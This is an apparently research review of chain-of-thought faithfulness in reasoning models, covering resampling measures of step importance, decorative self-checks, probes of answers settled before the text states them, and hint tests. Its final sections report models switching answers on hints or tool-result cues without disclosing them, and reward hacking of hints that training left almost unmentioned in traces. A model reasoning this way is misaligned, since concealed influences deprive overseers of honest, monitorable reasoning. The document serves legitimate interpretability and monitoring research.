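Macar and colleagues explain that a model would be unlikely to write the inserted sentence at that point, so it often ignores or quickly overrides it. Style alone can't explain this, because the model's own sentences from other contexts did no better than the handwritten ones. But the resampled sentences may also have been more specific. In one example, the model has been speculating about a stolen passcode, and the resampled sentence is "However, that's speculative." A handwritten alternative, "Actually, I'm not sure about this," doesn't identify what is doubtful.

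The results were less clear in mathematics, where most counts of verification and backtracking come from. The model failed to react to 9.2 percent of handwritten sentences and 32.3 percent of resampled ones. Resampled sentences still scored slightly higher on a five-point scale of local effect, at 3.84 against 3.49. In decision-making tasks, a weak response to a handwritten edit is therefore poor evidence that a step doesn't matter, but this may not be true in math.

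### Importance as advantage

Divergence shows how much the answers changed but not in which direction. It can also be large because wrong answers changed places with other wrong answers. Du and colleagues use a simpler measure from reinforcement learning, called advantage:

advantage = probability of the target result after the step − probability before the step

The target can be the correct answer or the answer the original trace reached. With the second target, the measure is called self-advantage. In an incorrect trace, a step that commits the model to its mistake has positive self-advantage, even though it makes a correct answer less likely. Most of the paper's results use self-advantage.

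Their opening example comes from a trace on a competition geometry problem. At step 220 the model writes that it may have "made an error in the problem setup" and that it will check again. At step 305 it writes that the error may be "in the coordinate assignment for point A". The first check had no effect on the probability of reaching the trace's final answer, which was correct. The second led the model to find a sign error in the point's position and raised the probability from about 52 to about 94 percent.

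With 50 continuations on each side, the calculation for step 305 is:

difference = 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42

standard error = √(0.52 × 0.48 / 50 + 0.94 × 0.06 / 50) ≈ 0.078

The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.57, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If all other answers form one group, the divergence is:

0.52 × ln(0.52 / 0.94) + 0.48 × ln(0.48 / 0.06) ≈ −0.31 + 1.00 = 0.69 nats

If the step had instead lowered the probability from 94 to 52 percent, the divergence would still be positive, at about 0.43 nats, even though the step would have done harm.

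A count of self-checks would give these two steps equal weight. Du and colleagues say that a reader can't tell from the text alone which is more important. That slightly exaggerates, since only the second step names a specific possible source of error, but a reader would have to work through the geometry to discover that the suspicion was right.

The table summarizes the four measures.

| Measure | Comparison group | Shows direction? |
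|---|---|---|
| Resampling importance (Bogdan and colleagues) | All continuations from before the step | No |
| Counterfactual importance (Bogdan and colleagues) | Those whose next sentence has a different meaning | No |
| Counterfactual++ importance (Macar and colleagues) | Those in which the idea never reappears | No |
| Advantage (Du and colleagues) | All continuations from before the step | Yes |

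### Finding the jumps in a noisy series

Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it changes the probability of the target result by more than 0.1 in either direction. Fifty continuations per point are too few to detect such a change by comparing neighboring points. When the probability is near one half, the standard error of the difference is about 0.10, as large as the effect. A single comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 392 continuations per point, or about 118,000 for a 300-step trace.

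Changepoint detection addresses this by combining neighboring points. In most traces the probability stays roughly level for a while and then jumps. An algorithm divides the series into level stretches, with a penalty for each extra division so that it doesn't treat every random fluctuation as a jump. A stretch of 25 points contains 1,250 continuations, which give a much more precise estimate of its level.

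The team then kept a jump only if it was at least 95 percent likely to exceed 0.1 and they could attribute it to a single step. Of 17,310 candidate jumps, 7,563 passed. The median size was about 0.31, well above the threshold.

To test the method, they split the 50 continuations at each point into two halves and looked for jumps in one half. Between 97 and 99 percent of the steps they found also qualified in the other half. When they instead compared neighboring points with an ordinary significance test, only 10 to 36 percent of the results held up, so a spike in a plot of accuracy along a trace may not be meaningful.

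The strict rules also make the method miss some real jumps. In simulations, it found about half of the jumps of size 0.15 and three quarters of those of size 0.2. If the probability instead rises steadily over five steps, the method usually attributes the whole rise to one of them. The team found signs of gradual change in at most 13 percent of traces, most often in the longer ones.

### How rare consequential steps were

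The experiments used three small Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Most of the results come from runs with the models' optional thinking mode turned off. Each model answered 180 math problems, ranging from grade-school exercises to the AIME, ten times each. The researchers divided the responses into steps at blank lines and sampled 50 continuations at each step.

For the smallest model, about 2 percent of steps were consequential with thinking off, and about 0.5 percent with thinking on. These shares depend partly on length, since a long trace can have as many consequential steps as a short one but a much lower share. Responses with thinking off had dozens of steps and sometimes more than 100, while those with thinking on had hundreds and sometimes more than 1,000.

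The lower figure is probably the better guide to reasoning models, since a response with thinking off is closer to an ordinary worked solution. But it comes from one small model on three sets of problems, and the researchers excluded traces longer than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total, because of the cost.

Du and colleagues had a language model sort the steps into nearly the same categories that Bogdan and colleagues used. The table shows which categories of steps were most often consequential for the smallest model.

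| Mode | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | Uncertainty management and self-checking | Stating the final answer |
| Thinking on | Active computation and uncertainty management | Stating the final answer |

With thinking off, the consequential role of stating the final answer suggests that the model often produced a wrong answer at the very end, without building up to it. With thinking on, the model reached wrong answers more gradually. In 59 percent of its incorrect responses, no single step accounted for half of the rise toward the wrong answer, compared with 39 to 46 percent for the models with thinking off.

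Both studies found that expressions of doubt and changes of direction matter more than most other steps. Their results differ on self-checking, which ranked low in the earlier study and high in the later one in correct responses with thinking off. The models with thinking off wrote few self-checks, so those estimates are uncertain. Perhaps a model that rarely checks does so mainly when something is wrong, while one that checks constantly produces many checks that find nothing. Neither study tests this explanation. The studies also used different measures, one the average effect size and the other the share of steps above a threshold.

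A high rank also doesn't mean that most steps in a category matter. When only 2 percent of all steps are consequential, a category with twice the average rate still consists almost entirely of steps with no measurable effect.

### Whether readers can find these steps in the text

Resampling would be unnecessary if a language model could identify the consequential steps by reading the text. Du and colleagues tested this with four judges, ranging from a 1.7-billion-parameter model to Qwen3-32B and including the newer Qwen3.6-27B. Each judge read the question, the target answer, the full response and one step, then estimated the step's advantage on a scale from −1 to 1.

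The researchers ranked the steps by the size of the estimates and measured how highly the consequential ones ranked. A random ranking scores about 0.02. A perfect judge would score around 0.6 rather than 1, because the labels come from noisy samples. The best judge scored 0.065 on problems from the main benchmarks and 0.080 on a set held back for testing. Larger judges did better than smaller ones, but all of them scored much closer to a random ranking than to a perfect judge.

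The same four models did better after the researchers fine-tuned them on the resampling results. The researchers call the fine-tuned models critics. The next table shows, for the main benchmarks, how many of the steps that the critics ranked in the top 0.5 percent were consequential. The ceiling is what an ideal critic could achieve given the noise in the labels.

| Responses | Random choice | Trained critics | Ceiling |
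|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | about 2% | 55–60% | about 61% |
| Correct | about 2% | 8–16% | 72% |

For incorrect responses, the critics' most confident choices were about as precise as the labels allowed. This may be partly because the final answer is often the consequential step there and is easy to recognize. Farther down the ranking, the critics' precision dropped to about half of what the labels allowed. For correct responses, even their most confident choices were usually wrong. Larger critics did little better than small ones, and the results were similar for responses from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

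However, the gap in the critics' performance between correct and incorrect responses depends on how a step's importance is measured. When the measure was whether a step made the correct answer more likely, the critics performed worse overall, but relative to random choice they did at least as well on correct responses as on incorrect ones. So these results don't establish that the important steps in successful reasoning are generally hard to identify from the text.

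Du and colleagues suggest that the text contains little usable information about a step's importance. The text up to a given point and the model together determine the probability of every answer, but a reader who has only the text doesn't know how that model tends to continue. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap using a different definition, which counts a step as important if the model can't reach the correct answer after its removal. A judge reading the text was at most 60 percent accurate, where guessing would score 50, while classifiers with access to the model's internal activity reached at least 80 percent.

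The benefit of better labeling is limited because a judge may correctly identify every self-check in a trace and still be unable to determine which ones changed the answer. Asking it to count only the "useful" checks would probably add a second, much less reliable judgment.

### What resampling can miss

A step can be logically necessary and still have an advantage of zero. A model that multiplies 17 by 24 needs 17 × 4 = 68 to reach 408. But if a researcher cuts the trace just before that line, a competent model will write it again in nearly every continuation, so the probability of answering 408 is the same before and after the step. If the researcher replaced the line with 17 × 4 = 58, the answer might well change. An advantage of zero therefore doesn't prove that a step is decorative, meaning that it reads as reasoning but has little or no effect on the answer.

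Other definitions of importance are meant to find necessary steps. In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace a step with an alternative, regenerate the rest and score the results. They keep the original step if the new versions score poorly. Nikankin and colleagues delete steps and make the model answer from what remains, so it can't write them again. These methods measure something different from resampling, so a step can be important by one standard and not by the other.

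Du and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but one of their conclusions seems to overlook it. With thinking mode on, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onward rose from 24 to 61 percent. They conclude that thinking mode helps mainly because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But the probability at the first step is the chance that the model will answer correctly after writing out all its reasoning. A model that always does long multiplication correctly would start with a probability near 1 but still need to write out every line of the working.

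When the answer is nearly certain from the start, resampling finds few consequential steps. With thinking off, almost every response to the AIME problems had at least one, but fewer responses did on easier problem sets. A strong cue in the prompt can have the same effect as an easier problem. Du and colleagues gave the smallest model, with thinking on, 100 posts in which people asked a forum whether they had behaved badly. Without a cue, 58 percent of responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt mentioned an expert who sided with the poster, the model agreed with the expert 95 percent of the time. Only 15 percent of those responses contained a consequential step.

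Bogdan and colleagues avoided near-certain answers by choosing problems that the model solved about half the time. This makes effects easier to find, but their results therefore describe difficult problems. On easier problems, more of the model's planning and doubt may have no effect on the answer. Resampling also can't show whether a check that found nothing would have caught a real error.

Macar and colleagues name the computation required as the main limitation of resampling and consider it better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. They also show a design that needs less computation, for researchers studying types of step rather than individual steps. They had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model decide whether to interview job candidates, generated 500 traces for each version of a resume, and sampled one continuation from each sentence. One continuation is too few to estimate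 a single sentence's effect, so they grouped similar sentences across traces and averaged the change in the share of "yes" decisions within each group.

In this experiment, the sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the share of positive decisions by up to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the resume. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99 percent of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, which the earlier text had already settled. A researcher who only compared sentence counts with outcomes would have ranked the second sentence as far more important.

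## Whether written checks do the checking they describe

Besides resampling, researchers have used four methods to test whether a written check does the checking it describes. They compare the model's first answer with its last, alter the text of the check, estimate the model's likely answer from its internal activity, or plant an error and see whether the model reacts. The results seem to conflict, partly because the same check can pass one test and fail another.

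### Comparing the first answer with the last

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what models write after they first reach an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of math problems. They used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to go through each trace line by line and list every candidate answer. A line counts as a candidate if it states an answer or leaves only a trivial step to it. For example, if a problem asks for the remainder after division by 1,000, a line that arrives at 123456 counts as the candidate 456. The text between two successive candidates counts as one reflection.

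A program marked each candidate answer right or wrong. The team called a reflection confirmatory if the answers just before and after it were both right or were the same wrong answer, and corrective if a right answer replaced a wrong one. More than 90 percent of reflections were confirmatory, and in most cases less than 2 percent were corrective.

The instructions to gpt-oss-120b probably inflate the confirmatory share. They require it to record every restatement of an answer, so "17 × 24 = 408" followed by "Therefore, the answer is 408" adds a confirmatory reflection even though the reasoning model checked nothing in between. Human readers accepted 94 percent of 426 candidates extracted by gpt-oss-120b, but they saw only what it had found, so their labels can't show how many candidates it missed.

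The confirmatory share also depends on how often the first answer is right. Qwen3-8B's first candidate was right 81.2 percent of the time, averaged over the five problem sets. A perfect checker would confirm all of those answers, so most of its reflections would be confirmatory too. A reflection that confirms the first answer can therefore still be a real check.

What happens to the wrong first answers is more informative. The table below shows this for Qwen3-8B, using the accuracies that Kang and colleagues report. The third column divides the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong. The result is a net figure because models sometimes abandon a right answer.

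| Problem set | First and final accuracy | Net share of wrong first answers fixed | Candidates per trace | Tokens after the first candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% and 82.1% | 2% | 4.27 | 3,676 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% and 70.8% | 9% | 3.72 | 3,705 |
| AMC | 91.6% and 92.8% | 14% | 5.77 | 3,472 |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% and 80.3% | 28% | 6.10 | 3,326 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% and 97.4% | 67% | 6.94 | 2,345 |

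MATH-500, a set of competition problems, is the easiest of the five for strong models. The gain is only 5.2 points, but that amounts to two thirds of the model's initial errors. Some of the gain may be spurious, because a first candidate that gpt-oss-120b misread would look like an error the model later fixed.

Another experiment in the paper provides a partial test. The team trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B's trace at the first one. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 97.4 to 94.4 percent, so the error rate rose from 2.6 to 5.6 percent. By this measure, the text after the first candidate still removes about half of the errors on MATH-500. Over all five sets, stopping early reduced token use by 29.9 percent and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

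Kang and colleagues conclude that models reflect more on easier problems and less on harder ones. Qwen3-8B did produce more candidates on the easier problems, averaging 6.94 per trace on MATH-500 and 4.27 on AIME 2024. But two of the eight models, gpt-oss-20b and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's output, produced fewer candidates on MATH-500 than on either AIME set. All eight models also wrote fewer tokens after the first candidate on MATH-500 than on either AIME set. Models seem to repeat or re-derive an easy answer more often, probably because each repetition takes only a few lines, but they don't write more text.

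### Altering the check

If a model uses a check, changing the numbers in it should sometimes change the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, applied this test to each sentence of a trace. They changed the sentence's numbers by 1, 2 or 3 in either direction, or deleted the sentence if it had no numbers. They then added "The final result is" to make the model answer immediately, and measured how much the change altered the probability of the answer it had given after its full trace.

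They ran the test twice for each sentence, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well. The true-thinking score averages the two effects, ignoring their direction:

true-thinking score = (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|) / 2

The second condition matters a lot for checks. In the example of 17 × 24, the first calculation already gives 408, so altering the check should make little difference. But if the earlier lines are altered to give 410, only the check still leads to 408. Suppose altering the check lowers the probability of answering 408 from 0.99 to 0.98 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.70 to 0.20 when they are not. The score is the average of the two differences, (0.01 + 0.50) / 2, or 0.255. The team treats steps that score 0.005 or less as decorative.

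On MATH, the dataset MATH-500 is drawn from, nearly 60 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative. The share was about 35 percent for the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

These shares cover all kinds of steps. Zhao and colleagues also sorted the decorative steps by type, using cues such as "check" and "verify" to identify self-checks. Most of the decorative steps were calculations, and some were self-checks. But this breakdown can't show what share of self-checks are decorative, because it leaves out the self-checks with higher scores.

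One example is a problem that asks for the side of an octagon to the nearest hundredth. The model has already reached 4.142 and rounded it to 4.14 when it writes, "Wait, but let me compute 10√2 − 10 more accurately." It gets 4.1421356, which also rounds to 4.14. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005.

A low score can have other causes, though. The model may be able to work out the answer internally, regardless of the text. Forcing an immediate answer can also hide a step's effect, as it did in Bogdan and colleagues' example. And the altered text can look so strange that the model disregards it, as Macar and colleagues suspected of some handwritten edits. In one printed example, the procedure changed the exponents in a trigonometric identity, so that sin² x became sin⁻¹ x in one place and sin⁵ x in another. A model that ignores the altered line could still have relied on the original.

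Low scores do identify text that a model can do without. When the team removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and had the model answer from the rest, the model kept most of its accuracy. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered its accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to make models use checks that they had ignored. They averaged a network's internal activity over steps that scored at least 0.9 and over steps that scored zero, then subtracted one average from the other. They steered the model by adding this difference to its activity during a chosen step. They tested this on cases where the earlier steps contained altered numbers and the self-check was correct, but the model still answered wrongly. Steering during the self-check recovered the right answer in at most about 51 percent of these cases, which suggests that the check contained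 information the model could have used.

However, random interference might account for some of that success. In a similar test, which aimed to make models disregard an altered step that had misled them, a random change of the same size restored the right answer in 21 to 77 percent of cases, depending on the model and problem set. The opposite test, which steered models toward an altered step they had ignored, gives better evidence that steering affects whether a model uses a step. Steered models gave a wrong answer in 14 to 60 percent of cases, compared with 1.5 to 21.5 percent under random changes, and the rate was higher with steering for every model and problem set.

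### Reading the answer before the trace states it

A model may settle on an answer long before it writes one. To find out when, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished trace:

- A probe, which is a small classifier that the team trained on the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text
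- A forced answer, for which they cut the trace and made the model choose immediately
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the unfinished trace and named the answer the model seemed to have chosen, or replied "N/A"

DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b answered two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually require several steps of reasoning.

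On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the trace, well before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The team compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose along the trace. For R1, the difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so much of the gap remained on the harder questions.

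Boppana and colleagues call a trace performative when the model is already confident but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. In one example, R1 answers a multiple-choice question about what the term "New World Order" meant. Before the trace begins, a probe assigns option B a probability of more than 90 percent. R1 then writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence doesn't change.

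The monitor's delay exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it was instructed to reply "N/A" when in doubt. But the forced answers don't depend on the monitor, and they show that R1 could often give its final answer with almost none of the trace. Difficulty also depends on the model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output, the probe's accuracy started near chance on the same MMLU-Redux questions and improved mostly in the second half of the trace.

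The team then looked at whether models also backtrack when they are already confident. Gemini labeled backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations as inflection points. According to the paper's abstract, these occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief, but the detailed results support a weaker claim.

| Inflection points per step on MMLU-Redux | Probe always at least 90% confident | All other traces |
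|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Inflection points were about half as common in traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90 percent. R1's overall rate of 0.038 per step implies that these traces still contained roughly 15 percent of its inflection points. The other column includes any trace in which confidence was below 90 percent at some point, even if it rose steadily, so it isn't limited to traces with large shifts.

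Within a trace, inflection points often did not coincide with changes in the probe's confidence. The team looked for inflection points in the ten steps after the probe's confidence in its leading answer changed by at least 20 percent. R1's reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a change as elsewhere on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, inflection points tended to come before the change. The results also varied with the number of steps and the size of change the team chose.

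The answer in the text and the answer the probe predicts do sometimes change together. In a question about the output of a line of Python 3 code, the probe at first predicts the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1's trace discusses the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction change to another answer. A reconsideration in R1's trace is therefore some evidence that the model was unsure about the question, but weak evidence that its answer was changing at that moment.

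### Planting an error

Kou and colleagues tested whether models write "wait" in response to mistakes. They took partial solutions with only correct steps and added one arithmetic error to a copy of each. A model continued both versions, and a script recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. The table compares the Olmo 3 base model with the same model after zero-RL training.

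| | Base model | After zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after an error (hit rate) | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" with no error (false-alarm rate) | 19.9% | 25.4% |

Both rates went up, so the hit rate alone can't show whether the model got better at detecting errors or just wrote "wait" more often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint sounds or lights, separates the two possibilities. It assumes that each step gives some amount of evidence of a mistake, more on average if the step is faulty, and that the model writes "wait" when the evidence passes a threshold.

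Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages for faulty and sound steps, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that the model needs fairly strong evidence before it writes "wait", and a negative c means that it needs little. The formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

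c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.84) is about 1. For the base model:

d′ = z(0.471) − z(0.199) = −0.073 + 0.845 ≈ 0.77

c = −½ × (−0.073 − 0.845) ≈ 0.46

After zero-RL:

d′ = z(0.737) − z(0.254) = 0.634 + 0.662 ≈ 1.30

c = −½ × (0.634 − 0.662) ≈ 0.01

Kou and colleagues report the last d′ as 1.29; the difference is due to rounding. The increase in d′ means that "wait" now distinguishes faulty steps from sound ones better. The fall in c means that the model also needs less evidence to write "wait". Its threshold has dropped from well above the midpoint to almost exactly on it.

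Better detection explains most of the rise in the hit rate. If training had only lowered the threshold, d′ would have stayed at 0.77, and the hit rate would have been about 54 percent at a false-alarm rate of 25.4 percent. The actual hit rate was nearly 20 points higher.

The result may not apply to other training methods. The measures changed less in the 7-billion-parameter Think version of Olmo 3, where reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning and preference tuning. For a set of revision markers including "wait", "hmm" and "actually", d′ rose from 0.82 to 1.02 and c fell from −0.14 to −0.19. In the zero-RL run, d′ for the same markers rose from 0.57 to 1.09 and c fell from 0.11 to −0.24.

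The test also covers only planted arithmetic errors, and a model may be much worse at detecting its own conceptual mistakes. Searching a trace for "wait" doesn't show whether the model fixed the error, since it can write the word, repeat the faulty calculation and continue.

### Why the same check can look real and idle

The planted-error result is compatible with the finding that most reflections confirm an answer, because when errors are rare, even a fairly good error signal will mostly appear after correct steps. Suppose 50 of 1,000 steps contain an error and the model writes "wait" at the rates measured after zero-RL. It would write "wait" after about 37 of the faulty steps and 241 of the sound ones, so only 13 percent of its "wait"s would follow an error. At the base model's rates, the figure is 11 percent. Someone reading these traces would mostly see the model doubt correct steps,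 even though it is far more likely to write "wait" after an error.

Each test could likewise lead to a different conclusion about the check of 17 × 24. The check repeats 408, so it counts as confirmatory. If the model can multiply the numbers without writing anything down, altering the check won't change its answer, so the check counts as decorative. A probe might detect 408 before the trace begins. But the model might still catch the error if someone changed the first result to 418.

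A real change of mind doesn't have to improve the answer. An unsure model can replace one wrong answer with another, or abandon a right one. Kang and colleagues categorize these two cases separately, and count neither as corrective. So backtracking can be a sign of real uncertainty in the data from Boppana and colleagues and still add little to accuracy.

A single figure for the share of idle checks would not mean much. R1 needs little of its trace for most MMLU-Redux questions but much more for GPQA-Diamond, and a small model may need its trace for both. Model size doesn't determine the share either, since Kimi-K2.6 had a higher share of decorative steps than the much smaller Nemotron3-Super-120B.

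Individual steps can score low even on hard problems. On AIME problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average true-thinking score of about 0.03, and only 6.4 percent of its steps scored above 0.3. The trace as a whole could still be necessary, because altering one sentence may have little effect when many others contain the same information.

The most direct test of these checks would combine parts of these designs. A researcher would plant an error before a check, let the model finish its reasoning, and compare the final answers with those from runs in which the model can't write a check. Kou and colleagues planted errors but recorded only whether a marker followed, while Zhao and colleagues measured the answer but made the model give it immediately. Running the experiment on easy and hard problems would also show whether checks that seem to have no effect on easy problems catch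 errors on hard ones.

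## How far unfaithful traces weaken the conclusions

Testing a check written in the trace can show what that check did, but not whether something the trace never mentions also influenced the answer. To look for such influences, researchers add an influence to the prompt and see whether the trace mentions it.

### The hint test

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a hint test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The procedure has four steps:

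1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favors a particular wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor chose B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to that option.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple share:

acknowledgment rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

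DeepSeek-R1 switched to the hinted option 1,193 times. A judge found that the model acknowledged the hint in 74.8 percent of those traces. In the remaining traces, about 300, the model gave other reasons for the new answer.

The hint may not have affected the answer in some of those 300 traces. Young ran each version of a question once, and a model unsure between two options can switch for reasons unrelated to the hint. Suppose a model picks B in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 30 of 100 with it. The hint then explains only about 10 of the 30 answers, and a trace that doesn't mention it could belong to one of the other 20.

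### From the first tests to reasoning models

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that models often followed the bias but rarely mentioned it.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the trace instead of the prompt in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cutting the trace short, adding a mistake to it, rewording it or replacing it with dots. Dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of a trace didn't come just from processing more tokens. Rewording made little difference, which suggests that the benefit didn't depend on information hidden in the exact phrasing.

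The model's reliance on its trace varied widely by task. The trace changed the model's answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems. These traces averaged only four sentences, so the results are weak evidence about traces hundreds of sentences long.

Reasoning models were somewhat more likely to mention a cue that changed their answer. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) placed a black square next to the correct option in several easy example questions, then next to a possibly wrong option in the test question. When the square changed the answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models without reasoning training, mentioned it 3 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for Qwen's reasoning model, 25 percent for DeepSeek's and 35 percent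 for Google's.

Chen, Benton and colleagues then tested six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. When the team used reinforcement learning to reward models for exploiting hints, the models exploited them more often but mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. Training can therefore make a behavior much more common with almost no sign of it in the trace.

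### Rates in 2026, and why they disagree

Young reused five of those hint types for the main comparison. Overall acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen, Benton and colleagues, which probably raised the rates.

These rates come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether each trace used the hint as a reason for its answer. Young also tried a cheaper method. A script searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and counted any match as an acknowledgment, and a panel of three language models judged the remaining traces. The table compares the two methods on the same 10,276 traces.

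| What the hint claims | Switched answers | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
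| All five | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The gap is largest for the expert hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports that the search and panel accepted 883 of these traces that Sonnet rejected, and rejected only two that Sonnet accepted. Agreement was barely above chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.06). A trace containing "The professor suggests B, but I should work this out myself" passes the search, even if it then presents B as the result of independent work. Sonnet could reject that trace because it doesn't offer the hint as a reason.

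The better method depends on the purpose. Someone monitoring the model may only need the trace to mention the hint, because that reveals the hint was there. A researcher who wants to explain the answer needs to know whether the trace gives the hint as a reason.

The choice of method also changes which models look most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the search and panel, at 98.9 percent, and seventh by Sonnet, at 68.3 percent. The companion paper to *Lie to Me* shows that the rankings differ between the two methods, although *Lie to Me* describes them as stable.

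Both methods have other weaknesses. The panel received only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, roughly 1,000 tokens, while the median OLMo-3-7B trace had 3,818 tokens. Young compared the methods only with each other, not with human labels, so neither has a known error rate. The companion paper reports 74.4 percent for the keyword search alone, but its breakdown by hint type implies about 82 percent.

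Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on how it receives the hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings. The information came either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. It was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference.

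They counted a trace as disclosing the influence only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer. Disclosure was less common for tool results than for user messages in all 15 models, and less common for raw material than for summaries. The models followed the cues at broadly similar rates in each condition, with averages between 43 and 58 percent. They combined the two rates into one:

undisclosed influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − disclosure rate)

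If half of the answers follow the cue and 60 percent of their traces state the decision to follow it, the cue's influence is undisclosed in 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, of all answers. This figure includes some answers that would have matched the cue anyway.

The gap between user messages and tool results was 8 points for GLM 5.2 but 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B, which had the third-highest acknowledgment rate in Young's data, as judged by Sonnet. A model's acknowledgment rate on exam questions with a hint in the prompt may therefore be a poor predictor of how it handles information it finds while using tools. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap.

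### What an unmentioned hint does to the rest of the trace

A hint could act at one point, for example by making the model jump to the suggested option at the end, or it could influence many small choices along the way. Macar and colleagues used resampling to distinguish these possibilities.

They gave exam questions to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's output, 100 times with a hint about a professor's opinion and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the suggested wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they picked one trace that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then did the following:

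1. Cut the trace after its first sentence.
2. Place that sentence under the same question with the hint removed.
3. Let the model continue 100 times, and record how often it reaches the hinted answer.
4. Repeat with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

Since the prompt no longer contains the hint, any remaining effect must come from the transplanted text. The hinted answer became more common as the transplanted part grew, usually in small steps rather than a jump at any one sentence. The model also didn't immediately reject the biased text, even without the hint.

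The curves would rise near the end in any case, because the last sentences of a trace often state the answer. The gradual rise before that is better evidence that the hint influenced many separate steps. But the team chose traces that reached the hinted answer, so the curves show how a hint works when it succeeds and can't be used to estimate how often hints succeed.

Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the model really is reasoning, but the hint biases which facts it recalls, how it presents them and whether it backtracks. The alternative is that the model settles on the hinted answer first and then writes a justification. They accept that the traces contain some after-the-fact justification, but argue that biased reasoning explains them better, partly because hints usually fail to change a model's answer.

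The word "wait" appeared 30 percent less often when the prompt contained a hint. Suppose a model writes "wait" ten times per trace on a set of plain exam questions, and seven times on similar questions that users have posted along with their own guesses. The guesses might have caused the whole difference by acting as hints. But the traces might not mention them, and a researcher could conclude that the model checks its work less on the second set because those questions are easier.

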